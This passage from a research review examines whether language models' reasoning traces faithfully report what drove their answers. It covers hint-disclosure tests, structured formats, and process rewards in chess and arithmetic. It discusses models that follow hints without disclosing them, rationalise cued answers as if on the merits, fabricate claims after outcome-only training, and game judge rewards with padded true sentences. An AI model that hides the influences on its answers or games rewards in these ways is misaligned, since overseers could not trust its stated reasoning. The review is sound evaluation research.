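AIME-2024 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. MATH-500 covers school and competition topics, and GSM8K contains word problems for younger pupils. ReFIne disclosed the hint more often in all twelve comparisons, at an average rate of 0.889 against 0.701.

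The gain varies widely between benchmarks. At 8B, it is about 30 points on AIME-2024 but only 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, where each model's results varied by 3 or 4 points between runs. The AIME figures also come from few problems, because the test has 30 and ReFIne's 8B model solves about two-thirds of them without a hint, so only about ten per run can count.

The result carries over to other settings. Sun and colleagues applied the same training to a model from a different family, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama. On AIME-2024 its disclosure rate was 0.947, against 0.586 for its Plain version. On GSM8K the rates were 0.912 and 0.660, and on GPQA-Diamond they were almost equal. The Qwen3 models, which were trained only on mathematics, also disclosed more hints than their Plain versions on questions about common sense, science and code. On common-sense questions, the 1.7B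 model's rate was 0.938, against 0.663 for Plain, though the two 8B models tied at 0.966. On AIME-2025, a newer competition, the 4B ReFIne model mentioned every hint that had changed its answer, while Plain mentioned 39.4%.

### Headings or rewards

The Plain model lacks both the headings and three of ReFIne's four rewards, so the comparison can't show whether the headings or the rewards raised disclosure. A model trained with SFT on the six sections but without GRPO would help separate the two effects. Sun and colleagues trained such a model, but they report only how it handles its own sections, not how often it discloses a hint.

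The reported results suggest that the reference reward changed the model's wording more than its reasoning. On AIME-2024, GRPO raised the share of the 8B model's derivations that mentioned the facts section from 32% to 87%, and the share that mentioned the plan from 36% to 92%. An AI judge, QwQ-32B, found that nearly all derivations used only the listed facts, with or without GRPO. The share it judged to follow the plan rose from 89% to 95% on AIME-2024 but fell from 96% to 94% on GPQA-Diamond. Adherence was already high without GRPO, so there was little room for improvement.

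The reference reward depends only on whether the derivation contains three words. A derivation with the sentence "my understanding is that the facts allow this plan" would receive the full reward. Sun and colleagues checked for such padding by asking Claude Opus whether each passage that cites a section uses that section's content. Opus judged that 91.8% to 98.0% of the references did, depending on the model and the test. This is good evidence against the charge that the model scatters the words at random, but it doesn't show whether the references have anything to do with disclosing hints.

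To measure what each reward contributes, the researchers retrained the 1.7B model with one reward removed at a time. Removing the reference reward lowered disclosure from 0.733 to 0.677 on AIME-2024 and from 0.863 to 0.795 on GPQA-Diamond. It made almost no difference on MATH-500 and raised disclosure from 0.749 to 0.793 on GSM8K. Removing the confidence reward raised disclosure slightly on GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. Training with all the rewards produced the highest disclosure rate only on AIME-2024.

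These differences are too small to interpret. When Sun and colleagues trained the 1.7B model three more times with identical settings, disclosure on MATH-500 ranged from 0.718 to 0.880. On GPQA-Diamond, two of the three new models scored 0.791 and 0.797, hardly above Plain's 0.786. Chance variation between training runs can therefore be larger than the effect of removing a reward.

A comparison with the original Qwen3 models is more informative. Sun and colleagues warn that it is not a fair baseline, since Qwen3's developers used far more data and undisclosed methods. That matters a good deal for accuracy. For disclosure, the original models show whether ReFIne raised the rate or Plain's training lowered it. These are the averages over the four tests:

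| Size | Original Qwen3 | Plain | ReFIne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 4B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 8B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

At 1.7B, ReFIne did not raise disclosure above the original model's level. It disclosed more than Plain because Plain's training reduced disclosure. At 4B, part of the gap between ReFIne and Plain has the same cause, but ReFIne also raised disclosure well above the original model's level. At 8B, both kinds of training raised disclosure, and ReFIne raised it more. The results therefore support the view at 4B and 8B, but not at 1.7B.

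Other work suggests that SFT on a format is not enough by itself to make reasoning faithful. *RSAT* (2026) describes small models that answer questions about tables and cite the cells they use. After SFT, about 99% of outputs had the right format and about 99% of citations were valid, but the average faithfulness score, which measures whether the cited cells support the reasoning, was only about 22%. The researchers then added GRPO with a reward for several properties of the output.

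*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar split for disclosure. SFT taught models to detect what had influenced their answers but not to state it, which they learned through reinforcement learning with counterfactual rewards. These rewards depend on how changing the input would change the answer. The explanations also became shorter, because the models learned to leave out anything that might be inaccurate.

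ReFIne has no reward for disclosure. Its gains at 4B and 8B need another explanation, and the facts section is the most likely one.

### What a list of facts discloses

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain partly to this section, because it encourages the model to list every premise, including a hint. This mechanism is plausible, but it weakens the result as evidence of faithfulness. The instructions for the training examples required Qwen3-8B to extract all the explicit quantities and constraints in the problem. A professor's statement about the answer is part of the problem, so a model that has learned to copy out what the problem states will copy the hint too, whether or not it uses it.

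The hint test can't detect this, since a model that lists every hint gets a perfect score. ReFIne was 1.28 times as likely as Plain to mention the hint across all problems, including those where the hint changed nothing. Zaman and Srivastava warn that checks for particular words can mislead because a trace may mention a cue that had no influence on the reasoning. Hase and Potts's score, which penalises such mentions, would be a better test of ReFIne.

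Copying also undermines the completeness condition of Jia and colleagues, under which the prompt should add almost nothing to what the trace reveals about the answer. If the facts section reproduces the whole prompt, the prompt can't add anything, so the trace meets the condition even if it gives a false account of how the model used what it copied.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, use a stricter measure. They give models questions along with cues about the user's preferences, such as political views, select the answers that follow the preference, and check whether the trace records a decision to tailor the answer to it. A trace that mentions the preference once and then argues for it as if on the merits does not count. By that standard, a trace that lists a professor's opinion in its facts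 section would count only if its derivation also included a statement that the model adopted the answer because the professor gave it.

Their results also suggest that ReFIne's test used an easy kind of hint, an explicit sentence in the user's message. They tested 15 models with cues in the user's message and cues in a software tool's output. Some cues stated the preference directly, while others were raw documents, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. All 15 models recorded the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message and when it was explicit. The difference between user-message cues and tool-output cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

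A facts section may help with cues from tools if the model also lists what the tools return. It is less likely to help with a preference the model has to infer, and it can't include an influence that isn't in the input. For example, if training had given the model a general tendency to side with landlords, nothing in the lease or the agent's question would reveal it.

A higher disclosure rate also doesn't guarantee fewer hidden influences, because a model may follow hints more often. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of all cued answers that follow the cue without recording the decision:

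unrecorded share = share that follows the cue × (1 − share of those that records the decision)

A similar issue affects ReFIne, whose accuracy rose 1.35 times as much as Plain's when the hint was present. Suppose the 8B ReFIne model used the hint 135 times for every 100 times that Plain did. It would leave about 6 uses undisclosed on AIME-2024, compared with 34 for Plain, and 19 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 18. These figures are rough because 1.35 is an average over all the tests, but the small gain in disclosure on GPQA-Diamond could disappear. Since the professor was always right, using the hint more often looked like an advantage here. With wrong hints, it could lower accuracy, as it did for Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

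Copying the hint is still useful because a reader who sees "a professor indicates the answer is 204" under facts knows that the answer needs an independent check, even if the model would have copied the line anyway. But the list may also contain ten other facts, and the reader can't tell from the list which of them determined the answer.

### Changing the numbers in the early sections

The other half of the argument is that the early sections commit the model. To test this, Sun and colleagues took traces with right answers and multiplied every number in the understanding, facts and plan sections by a random factor between two and five. The model then wrote the derivation and the answer again. Accuracy had been 100% by construction, and it fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

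| Model | AIME-2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFIne 1.7B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 37.3 |
| ReFIne 4B | 36.8 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 22.0 |
| ReFIne 8B | 18.8 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 9.5 |

If the sections had no effect on the model's answers, changing them should make no difference. However, the experiment has no control in which the model writes the derivation again from unaltered sections, and some right answers would become wrong on a second attempt even then. This matters most for the largest drop, on GPQA-Diamond, where the 1.7B model's ordinary accuracy is 25%, about what guessing among four options would give. Many of its right answers there must have been lucky, and a second attempt would often have missed them. The 37-point drop on GSM8K is better evidence, because the same model normally solves 84% of those problems.

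The results for the 8B model are harder to reconcile with the idea of commitment. On MATH-500 it still reached the right answer in more than 95% of cases, although every number in its facts section was wrong. Sun and colleagues read the traces and found that the larger models start with the altered numbers, notice that they don't match the original problem and correct themselves. They see this as a sign of stronger reasoning, which is fair for a user who wants the right answer. The trace may also be faithful if the derivation describes the correction. But the facts section didn't commit the model to those numbers, because the model could still consult the original problem. On every test, the drops in accuracy are smaller for larger models, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

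Sun and colleagues claim only that the experiment supports "commitment" faithfulness, meaning that the derivation follows what the model stated earlier. They leave open whether the trace reflects the model's internal computation. In this report's terms, the judges' commitment scores measure consistency between sections, and altering the numbers tests causal dependence. Human judges found less consistency than AI judges did. Claude Opus judged that 96% to 100% of derivations kept to each section, while workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk put the figure at 83% to 94% for the 8B model.

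In a related experiment on the self-assessment, Sun and colleagues randomly replaced words and numbers in the reasoning, kept the final answer and had the model score its confidence again. Average confidence fell for every model on every test. It fell from 6.7 to 5.2 for the 1.7B model on AIME-2024, but only from 9.80 to 9.67 for the 8B model on GSM8K. Unless the damage was very light, a real review of the reasoning should have lowered the 8B model's score by more.

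### Readability and accuracy

ReFIne was also meant to make traces easier to read, though readability is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. QwQ-32B rated its traces clearly more readable, but the other judges' results were less decisive. Claude Opus rated the 8B traces equally readable in 52.0% of comparisons, ReFIne more readable in 26.3% and Plain more readable in 21.7%. People preferred ReFIne in 52.4% of comparisons and Plain in 46.7%, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 240 judgements. Strong preferences favoured ReFIne, 26.4% to 10.1%. However, 56% preferred Plain on MATH-500.

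How much accuracy ReFIne loses depends on the difficulty of the problems. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, ReFIne and Plain differ very little in accuracy, and ReFIne's traces are generally shorter at 4B and 8B. On AIME-2025, ReFIne solved 56.7% of problems at 8B and 47.7% at 4B, compared with 68.3% and 57.0% for Plain. ReFIne also scored lower at every size on two years of problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Outside mathematics, the 1.7B model lost more than seven points on code questions, while the 8B model scored slightly higher on a set of science questions. The Llama version lost between one and four and a half points.

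Sun and colleagues describe the loss as an expected trade-off, since Plain trains only for right answers and ReFIne trains for several things at once. The reward formula suggests one way this could happen. If two traces both comply with the format, contain the three words and state the same confidence p, the one with the right answer gets an extra 0.25 for correctness and 0.25 × (2p − 1) from the confidence term, a total of p/2. A right answer therefore gets 0.5 more reward than a wrong one at a confidence of 10 out of 10, but only 0.1 more at 2 out of 10. The extra reward for a right answer is smallest where the model is least confident, which will often be on the hardest problems.

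The 1.7B experiments don't support this. Removing the confidence reward raised accuracy on AIME-2024 by less than one point and lowered it slightly on the other three tests. Removing the reference reward lowered accuracy on all four, by 1.3 to 3.2 points. The loss at 8B may have a different cause. Training a model with the six headings and a reward only for correct answers would show how much of that loss comes from the format itself.

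## The view that models learn the form without the reasoning

ReFIne's traces almost always followed its format, but a model can fill in six sections in order without using them to reach its answer. Sceptics argue that a template is easier to learn than the reasoning it stands for, because the headings are the same in every example while the content varies. Training can therefore teach a model the template without the reasoning. Outcome-only training doesn't prevent this, and may let the claims in the sections get worse, because it never checks them.

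The modest version of this view is that a model can learn the template without the reasoning. The strong version is that models usually do, and that their answers depend little on what they write in the sections. Cases where a model follows the format closely but answers incorrectly support the modest version. The strong version also needs evidence that changing the content of a trace has little effect on the answer.

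### Full compliance and no right answers

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer questions from a set of documents, only some of them relevant. Their method, CRAFT, applies GRPO to five templates. The fullest has a plan, a list of the documents the model will rely on, the reasoning and the answer. The others leave out one or more of these parts, and the shortest has only the answer. The reward is an equally weighted sum of as many as four scores: for the format, the listed documents, the correctness of the answer, and an AI judge's assessment of whether the sections agree with each other and with the documents.

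The table shows results after training. The ranges cover three sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

| Model and template | Followed the format | Right answers | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, reasoning and answer | 99.5% | 0% | 85–92% |
| 0.5B, plan, reasoning and answer | 0% | 0–0.1% | 41–50% |
| 0.5B, answer only | 100% | 24–37% | – |
| 3B, plan, reasoning and answer | 15.6% | 32–55% | 1–27% |
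| 3B, reasoning and answer | 98.8% | 35–62% | 66–87% |
| 7B, plan, reasoning and answer | 98.5% | 52–77% | 85–96% |

The first row is the clearest case of form without substance. Before training, the 0.5B model followed this template about 1% of the time. Training raised that to 99.5%, but the model got no answers right. Answers had to match a reference exactly, but strict scoring can't explain much of this, because the word overlap with the reference answers was only 2% to 4%. With the answer-only template, which didn't require it to write the reasoning, the model learned to get 24% to 37% of the questions right, so they weren't simply too hard for a model of this size.

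The reward allows models to learn the form without the reasoning. A trace that uses the right headings and satisfies the judge can earn up to two of the three points even if its answer is wrong. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, training on that group can only improve the heading and judge scores.

The judge passed most of these traces because it checks only whether the reasoning supports the answer and whether the documents support the reasoning. It doesn't compare the answer to the reference answer, so a trace that copied a true but irrelevant sentence and repeated it as the answer could pass both checks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the pass rate "faithfulness", and state that the term doesn't refer to the model's internal computation. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 93% of its checks, but they looked only at traces from the 7B model.

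A model can also answer correctly without following the format. With the plan, reasoning and answer template, the 3B model rarely followed the format but got 32% to 55% of answers right, up from 17% to 38% before training. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets, 1.5% of its traces followed the format and 32% of its answers were right. A program that rejected badly formatted traces would have discarded most of those correct answers.

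### A six-phase format from Indian logic

Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, reports a similar split with a much more demanding template. It comes from Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian philosophy that joins logic to the study of how people come to know things. One of his example puzzles has Alice, Bob and Carol owning a cat, a dog and a fish between them. Alice doesn't have the cat, and Bob has the dog. A trace has to go through six phases:

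- Doubt: the model classifies the uncertainty as one of five types. Here, several people could own the same pet.
- Sources of knowledge: the model sorts its evidence into perception (facts the puzzle states), inference, comparison with similar problems, and testimony (general principles such as the laws of logic).
- Five-part syllogism: the model gives a thesis, a reason, a universal rule with an example, the application of the rule to this case, and the conclusion. Most puzzles need several of these.
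- Counterfactual test: the model assumes the opposite of its conclusion and looks for a contradiction. If Alice didn't have the fish, she would have no pet at all.
- Fallacy check: the model goes through five kinds of bad reason, such as a circular one.
- Ascertainment: the model gives its answer and marks it as definite knowledge or as a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

Sathish wrote 55 examples and used 44 of them to fine-tune an 8B distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, keeping the other 11 for validation. The model answered all 10 test problems correctly, but only 4 of its traces passed the format check. He concludes that the model learned the substance of the method before its form, the opposite of the sceptical view.

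The untuned model's score undermines that conclusion. In the only test that compared both versions under the same conditions, each got 40% of the answers right. The test cut outputs off at 256 tokens, far too few for traces that average over 3,000, so it may understate both models' accuracy. Even so, it provides no evidence that the training improved the 8B model's answers. The model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces and may have been able to solve such puzzles without the six phases.

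The ten-out-of-ten score is doubtful. Sathish's breakdown by problem type adds up to only four right answers, which matches neither the 8B model's ten nor the five he reports for a smaller 3B model. Two of the ten test problems also have the same identifiers as examples he wrote for training.

The format failures, which occurred in 6 of the 10 traces, are more informative. Two traces lacked the fallacy check and one lacked the ascertainment. The other three had every section but used an invalid name for the type of doubt or left out a justification. No trace had its sections in the wrong order, so 7 of the 10 complied if compliance means only that the sections are present and in order. After 44 examples, the model had learned the outline fairly well but was worse at the rules for filling it in, as the sceptical view would predict.

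### Copying the pattern of the training examples

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that such splits arise because a model's trace reproduces patterns from its training examples and works only on questions close to those examples. To control what a model had seen, they trained models from scratch on letter puzzles built from two operations. A rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. When a puzzle applies two operations in sequence, the trace gives the letters after the first and the answer gives them after the second.

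One model trained only on "rotate, then shift" was asked to rotate HUSP twice. It wrote the correct first step, UHFC, but then wrote "shift" instead of the second rotation and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because two rotations of 13 places cancel out.

The same thing happened on a larger scale. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations always got the intermediate step right on the fourth pair, but they got the answer right in only 0.01% of cases. Other models were trained on one order of rotation and shift, then tested on the reverse order. Their answers were all correct because the order doesn't affect the result, but none of their steps matched the reference.

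The mismatched steps that Zhao, Tan and colleagues call unfaithful may well be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. If the model did rotate first, the trace records what it did, as the tenant's trace recorded the mistake with the dates. The experiment does show that a model may follow a familiar procedure instead of the one in the question.

A model may also keep to the lengths it saw in training. One model trained on two rotations was asked to rotate AABD once, which gives NNOQ. It wrote eight letters where there should have been four, added a second rotation and answered AABD. Another model, trained on four-letter strings, gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter puzzle.

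A deliberation format similarly fixes the number of sections. If every training example has an argument for each side, a model might invent an argument for a tenant who has none. The letter puzzles don't test this, but they make it reasonable to check.

The researchers also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. Both solved every two-step puzzle, no one-step puzzles and at most 0.26% of three-step puzzles, so the effect isn't confined to tiny models. But the fine-tuning showed each model about three million puzzles, counting repeats, all of the same narrow kind. The result is evidence of what narrow training can do to a capable model, but only weak evidence about models that learn from varied material. The problem may also be easy to fix. The models trained from scratch quickly learned the missing kind of puzzle when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning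 data. A developer could likewise include some examples in which one side has no argument.

### Rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning

If a model can learn to write reasoning it doesn't use, an obvious remedy is to reward it for using that reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this on an assistant that follows synthetic group conversations and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak at about 13% of the points, for example when the group has accepted a wrong deadline.

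The experiments used Qwen3-8B, which can run with its reasoning switched on or off. With reasoning off, the untrained model spoke almost all the time, including at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, that figure fell to 23.2%, but the model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken. This difference in behavior mattered for the reward.

The reward, which they used with GRPO, was:

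r = c × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here c is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, and dep is 1 if the model decides differently after its full reasoning than after a version cut off partway, and 0 otherwise. A right decision therefore gets a reward of 1.3 if it depends on the full reasoning and 1 if it doesn't, while a wrong decision gets 0. This formula rewards a form of causal dependence, which a format reward does not.

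Mendi and Bent added a control to test what dep measures. Cutting the untrained model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, and the model tends to speak when reasoning is off. Mendi and Bent conclude that disturbing the reasoning pushes the model back towards that habit, so the raw figure overstates how much the model relies on what it writes.

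They therefore measure dependence on content by the difference between the two figures. Half of the real reasoning preserves the original decision 12.6 percentage points more often than filler does. The effect is modest, but too large to be due to chance.

Rewarding dependence did not increase it. Three training runs with the bonus for dependence gave gaps of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, all below the untrained model's 12.6. Three runs that rewarded only right decisions gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0. The runs with the bonus have the higher average, but runs with the same reward differed by as much as 18 points, so three runs of each kind are too few to establish a difference. The quality of the decisions also hardly changed.

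Mendi and Bent explain the result by proposing that a model can come to depend on the presence of reasoning without depending more on its content. Suppose silence is the right response, and the model stays silent after any complete block of reasoning but speaks when the block is cut short. It earns a reward of 1.3 every time, even if the block contains nothing relevant. This flaw in the reward is real, but it is less certain that it explains the result, because they inferred the explanation from the control and did not measure it directly.

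The control result has another possible explanation. The filler removed the block's content but kept its usual length, so a model that needed only the presence of a block should have kept its decisions. Instead, 40.3% of them changed. The model may default to speaking when it has no usable reasoning. In that case, some of the 40.3% reflects dependence on content, and 12.6 points is an underestimate.

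The reward may also have failed for a simpler reason. In the original training set-up, all the outputs in about 15 of every 16 groups received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A longer run with more varied outputs reduced this to about 3 in 16. The decisions got no better, but Mendi and Bent don't report whether that run changed how much the model depended on its reasoning.

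Training did seem to make the traces look better. The untrained model's stated reason for speaking matched the reference category in 37.8% of cases, compared with 42.5% after training for right decisions and 47.4% with the bonus. But the content of the traces influenced the decisions no more than before, so the better match doesn't indicate more faithful reasoning. The improvement may also be noise, because two people who labelled the same traces agreed on the category for only 38% of them.

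Other results count against the strong form of the view. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the decision from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, barely above the 0.63 of a classifier that had only the text of the conversation. The probe's score was still about the same three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.98 at the end. On longer conversations the probes found a modest early signal, but they still predicted the decision much better after the reasoning, so the model was apparently not justifying a choice it had already made.

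All of these traces were free-form, so applying the lesson to templates is an inference. A model might come to depend on having a filled grounding section before it answers, even if the section doesn't contain the right clause. A researcher could test this in the tenant's case by deleting the whole section in one version and, in another, keeping the heading but replacing clause 14 with neutral text. If the conclusion changes only when the section is deleted, the model needs the section but not the clause. Sarwar and colleagues used a similar control for accuracy with their blanked-out "outcomes".

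### Whether larger models escape the problem

Much of this evidence comes from small models or very small tests. CRAFT's most striking failure came from a model with half a billion parameters, and *Pramana* has ten test problems. Within CRAFT, the gap between following the template and answering correctly narrows as models grow. The 7B models followed every structured template in at least 98.5% of traces and got between 48% and 78% of answers right. They had less to learn, though, because the 7B model already followed three of the four structured templates at least 94% of the time before training.

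CRAFT also allows a fairer test of whether the reasoning section contributes to the answer. In the runs without the judge's reward, the reasoning-and-answer and answer-only templates earn the same two rewards, for format and for the right answer. At 7B, adding the reasoning section lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on MuSiQue but raised it by 1.1 points on HotpotQA and about 13 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 13-point gain is hard to explain if the section is only for show, though some of it could come from the extra computation that a longer output allows. A filler control would help separate that from the effect of the content.

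Using a larger model better addresses the objection that models can't reason under the headings than the objection that they don't need to. A larger model can solve more problems without using the reasoning in its own sections. ReFIne's 8B model often did so when Sun and colleagues altered the numbers in its early sections. Larger models may therefore write better reasoning in each section but depend on it less.

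## The view that structure helps by making claims checkable

A format can be useful even if a model learns its headings faster than the reasoning, because it puts each claim where a program can find it. In a free-form trace about the tenant's notice, a program can't easily identify the sentence that gives the date the letter arrived. If every trace has a line that begins "The letter reached the landlord on", the program can read the date and check that it is three days after 29 May. Training can then reward the model for a correct date as well as a correct answer. On this view, the improvement comes from rewarding true claims, and the format helps only by making that reward easy to compute.

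A process reward is a reward for the content of individual reasoning steps. It often comes from a second neural network that scores the steps, but this network takes computing time and makes mistakes. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the network with fixed rules, a method they call verifiable process supervision. They tested it mainly on chess, where engines play far better than any person and can check most of what a model writes about a position.

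### Chess traces that an engine can check

The model receives a position and a list of legal moves and has to find the best one. Training starts with SFT on 10,000 traces, which the researchers generated from positions that the chess engine Stockfish had already analysed. Each trace discusses three candidate moves in the same format, listing what the move captures, whether it leads to check or mate, how play would probably continue, the advantage in pawns and the player's chance of winning. It ends by naming the best move. In one example, Black's rook takes a pawn on f4, and the trace gives Black an 87.03% chance of winning. The wording hardly varies, so simple pattern matching can extract each claim.

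SFT teaches the model how to state such claims, but not how to get them right. That is the job of the second stage, GRPO on chess puzzles, with this reward:

R = R_form + R_acc + λ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇)

R_form is the format reward. R_acc is a small chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the model's chosen move. The constant λ sets how much the claims count, and Kim and colleagues set it to 1. Each r scores one type of claim from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1.

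Six of the scores compare the trace with the rules of chess or the engine's analysis. They cover captures, checks, mates, the continuation, the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning. The other score measures consistency, meaning whether the model's final move is the one its own trace gives the highest chance of winning.

Numerical claims can earn partial credit. A stated chance of winning scores 1 if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and 0 if it is 10 or more points away. Between those limits, the score falls linearly. If the engine gives 84% and the model writes 80%, the score is 1 − (4 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.61. A missing claim scores 0.

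The weights change during training, so that the model keeps working on the claims it finds hardest. For each type of claim, the training program keeps a running average μ of the model's scores and computes

w_k = e^(1 − μ_k) / [e^(1 − μ₁) + … + e^(1 − μ₇)]

A minimum weight prevents any type of claim from dropping out. Suppose there were only three types, with average scores of 0.95 for checks, 0.40 for the chance of winning and 0.05 for continuations. The exponentials are 1.05, 1.82 and 2.59, which give weights of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.47. A trace that improves its continuation score from 0.4 to 0.7 earns an extra 0.14, compared with 0.10 under equal weights.

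During training, the weight on continuations rose from 0.14 to 0.24, while the weight on checks soon fell to the minimum of 0.05. Changing the weights helped only modestly after SFT on 10,000 positions, but after SFT on a million, it reduced the error in the stated chance of winning by 15% compared with fixed weights.

### What outcome-only training did to the claims

Kim and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3-8B on positions it had not seen:

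| | SFT only | SFT, then outcome-only GRPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the best move | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| Average error in chance of winning | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Final move consistent with the trace | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 |
| Described captures correctly | 0.399 | 0.215 | 0.615 |
| Different moves considered | 2.19 | 1.65 | 3.10 |
| Broke the format | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

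All three versions learned the same format from the same examples, so the differences come from the rewards. ReFIne's comparison with its Plain version couldn't separate the effects of the format from those of the rewards. Outcome-only training more than doubled the share of best moves but made most of the claims worse, while format failures stayed at 0.3%. A developer who monitored only accuracy and format compliance would not have noticed that the claims had got worse. Outcome-only training also reduced the consistency of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model from 0.978 to 0.312.

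Some of this decline comes from models omitting figures rather than getting them wrong. Kim and colleagues count a missing chance of winning as an error of 100 percentage points. After outcome-only training, the smaller Qwen3-4B had an average error of 100 percentage points and a consistency of 0, which is what a model would score if it stopped giving these figures altogether. That would be unsurprising, since training no longer rewarded them. But in several positions, an outcome-only model also made up a forced mate in ten moves.

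The full method made the trace more accurate without making the model much better at finding the best move. Even the improved claims are often wrong. Their average error is 0.218, or about 22 percentage points, which is more than twice the error at which a claim stops receiving any reward. A reader could easily check such a trace but shouldn't trust it without doing so.

### The same method on arithmetic

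Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. One rule checks whether each calculation in the trace gives the stated result, and another checks whether the final answer matches the trace's conclusion.

| | Right answers | Calculations correct | Answer matches the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
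| SFT, then outcome-only GRPO | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Full method | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Outcome-only training reduced consistency here too. Kim and colleagues' summary says that it also reduced arithmetic accuracy, but in this table arithmetic accuracy improved slightly. It fell only in a further experiment with the base version of the model, from 0.669 to 0.618.

The rule for calculations is also weaker than an engine, because it can confirm that a calculation is correct but not that the problem requires it. In the problem about Janet's ducks, "16 × 2 = 32" would pass, although Janet doesn't sell all 16 eggs.

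### Where no engine exists

Most questions have no equivalent of Stockfish. In the tenant's case, a program can check the quotation and the dates, but it can't determine which side has the better argument when the lease is ambiguous. Developers then have to find a partial substitute, such as a citation check in law or a rubric in medicine, or ask another model to judge the trace.

Kim and colleagues replaced the engine-based rewards for chess with scores from a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rated each trace for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The trained model's traces were often informal thinking aloud, and a separate judge, GPT-4o, rated them 2.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for the full method. The model judge also added about 25% to the training time, while the rules added about 3%. But the judge's four criteria mostly concern how an analysis reads, so the experiment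 doesn't show how well a judge would do if asked to check facts.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, trained a judge that reads a set of documents and a trace and decides whether the documents state or logically imply each step. Pham and colleagues call this "context faithfulness" and distinguish it from "process faithfulness", which is whether the trace reflects how the model decided. In this report's terms, context faithfulness covers grounding and part of soundness.

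To train the judge, they had three language models label the steps in a large set of traces, and kept mostly traces on which all three agreed. They then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, with and without the judge's score in the reward. The table gives the average share of steps that another model, Qwen3.5-27B, found to be supported.

| Size | Before GRPO | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and steps |
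|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding steps also improved the answers at every size. On questions that combine several documents, the 8B model's F1 score rose from 60.2 to 63.5. This is better than the result in chess, where true claims barely changed accuracy. But the gain in grounding is large only for the smallest model. Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the three models that labelled the judge's training data, so the trained models may partly have learned what Qwen3.5-27B accepts. A second evaluator, Gemma-4-31B, gave similar results, but another Gemma 4 model had also labelled the data. People would have to check the trained models' traces to settle this.

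### What a model judge can miss

Pham and colleagues also tested judges on 437 traces that people had labelled step by step. A judge that found every unsupported step without raising a false alarm would score 100. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 81.5. Qwen3-8B scored 49.6, and 71.2 after training on the researchers' data. They chose traces on which model judges had disagreed, so judges should do better on ordinary ones. But hard cases matter more in reinforcement learning, because it reinforces any step the judge wrongly accepts.

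Checking only the answer would miss much more, because 49.5% of the test traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) took unsupported statements from traces with correct answers and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. Two small models answered 59% and 49% of these questions in ways the passage didn't support. This suggests that the statements often reflected a real misreading, though the researchers kept the question with the most errors out of every five and had no comparison set based on true statements.

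A judge that considers one sentence at a time can also reward sentences that are true but useless. Nie and colleagues gave a sentence +1 if the passage supported it and −1 if it didn't, and found that their models learned to write such sentences. In the tenant's case, a model could collect points by restating clause 14 five times. Nie and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows each time a sentence closely repeats the same earlier one. They also applied the sentence rewards only when the final answer was right.

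Their results raise doubts about how much the reward for true claims achieves alone. The full method also used resampling, in which the model went back to the text before any sentence the judge found unsupported and tried again. This let GRPO compare a good and a bad continuation of the same opening. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the passage supported 66.2% of answers before training and 79.8% after training with the full method. Training without resampling raised this to only 67.2%, although accuracy still improved.

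### Rewarding the parts of an argument

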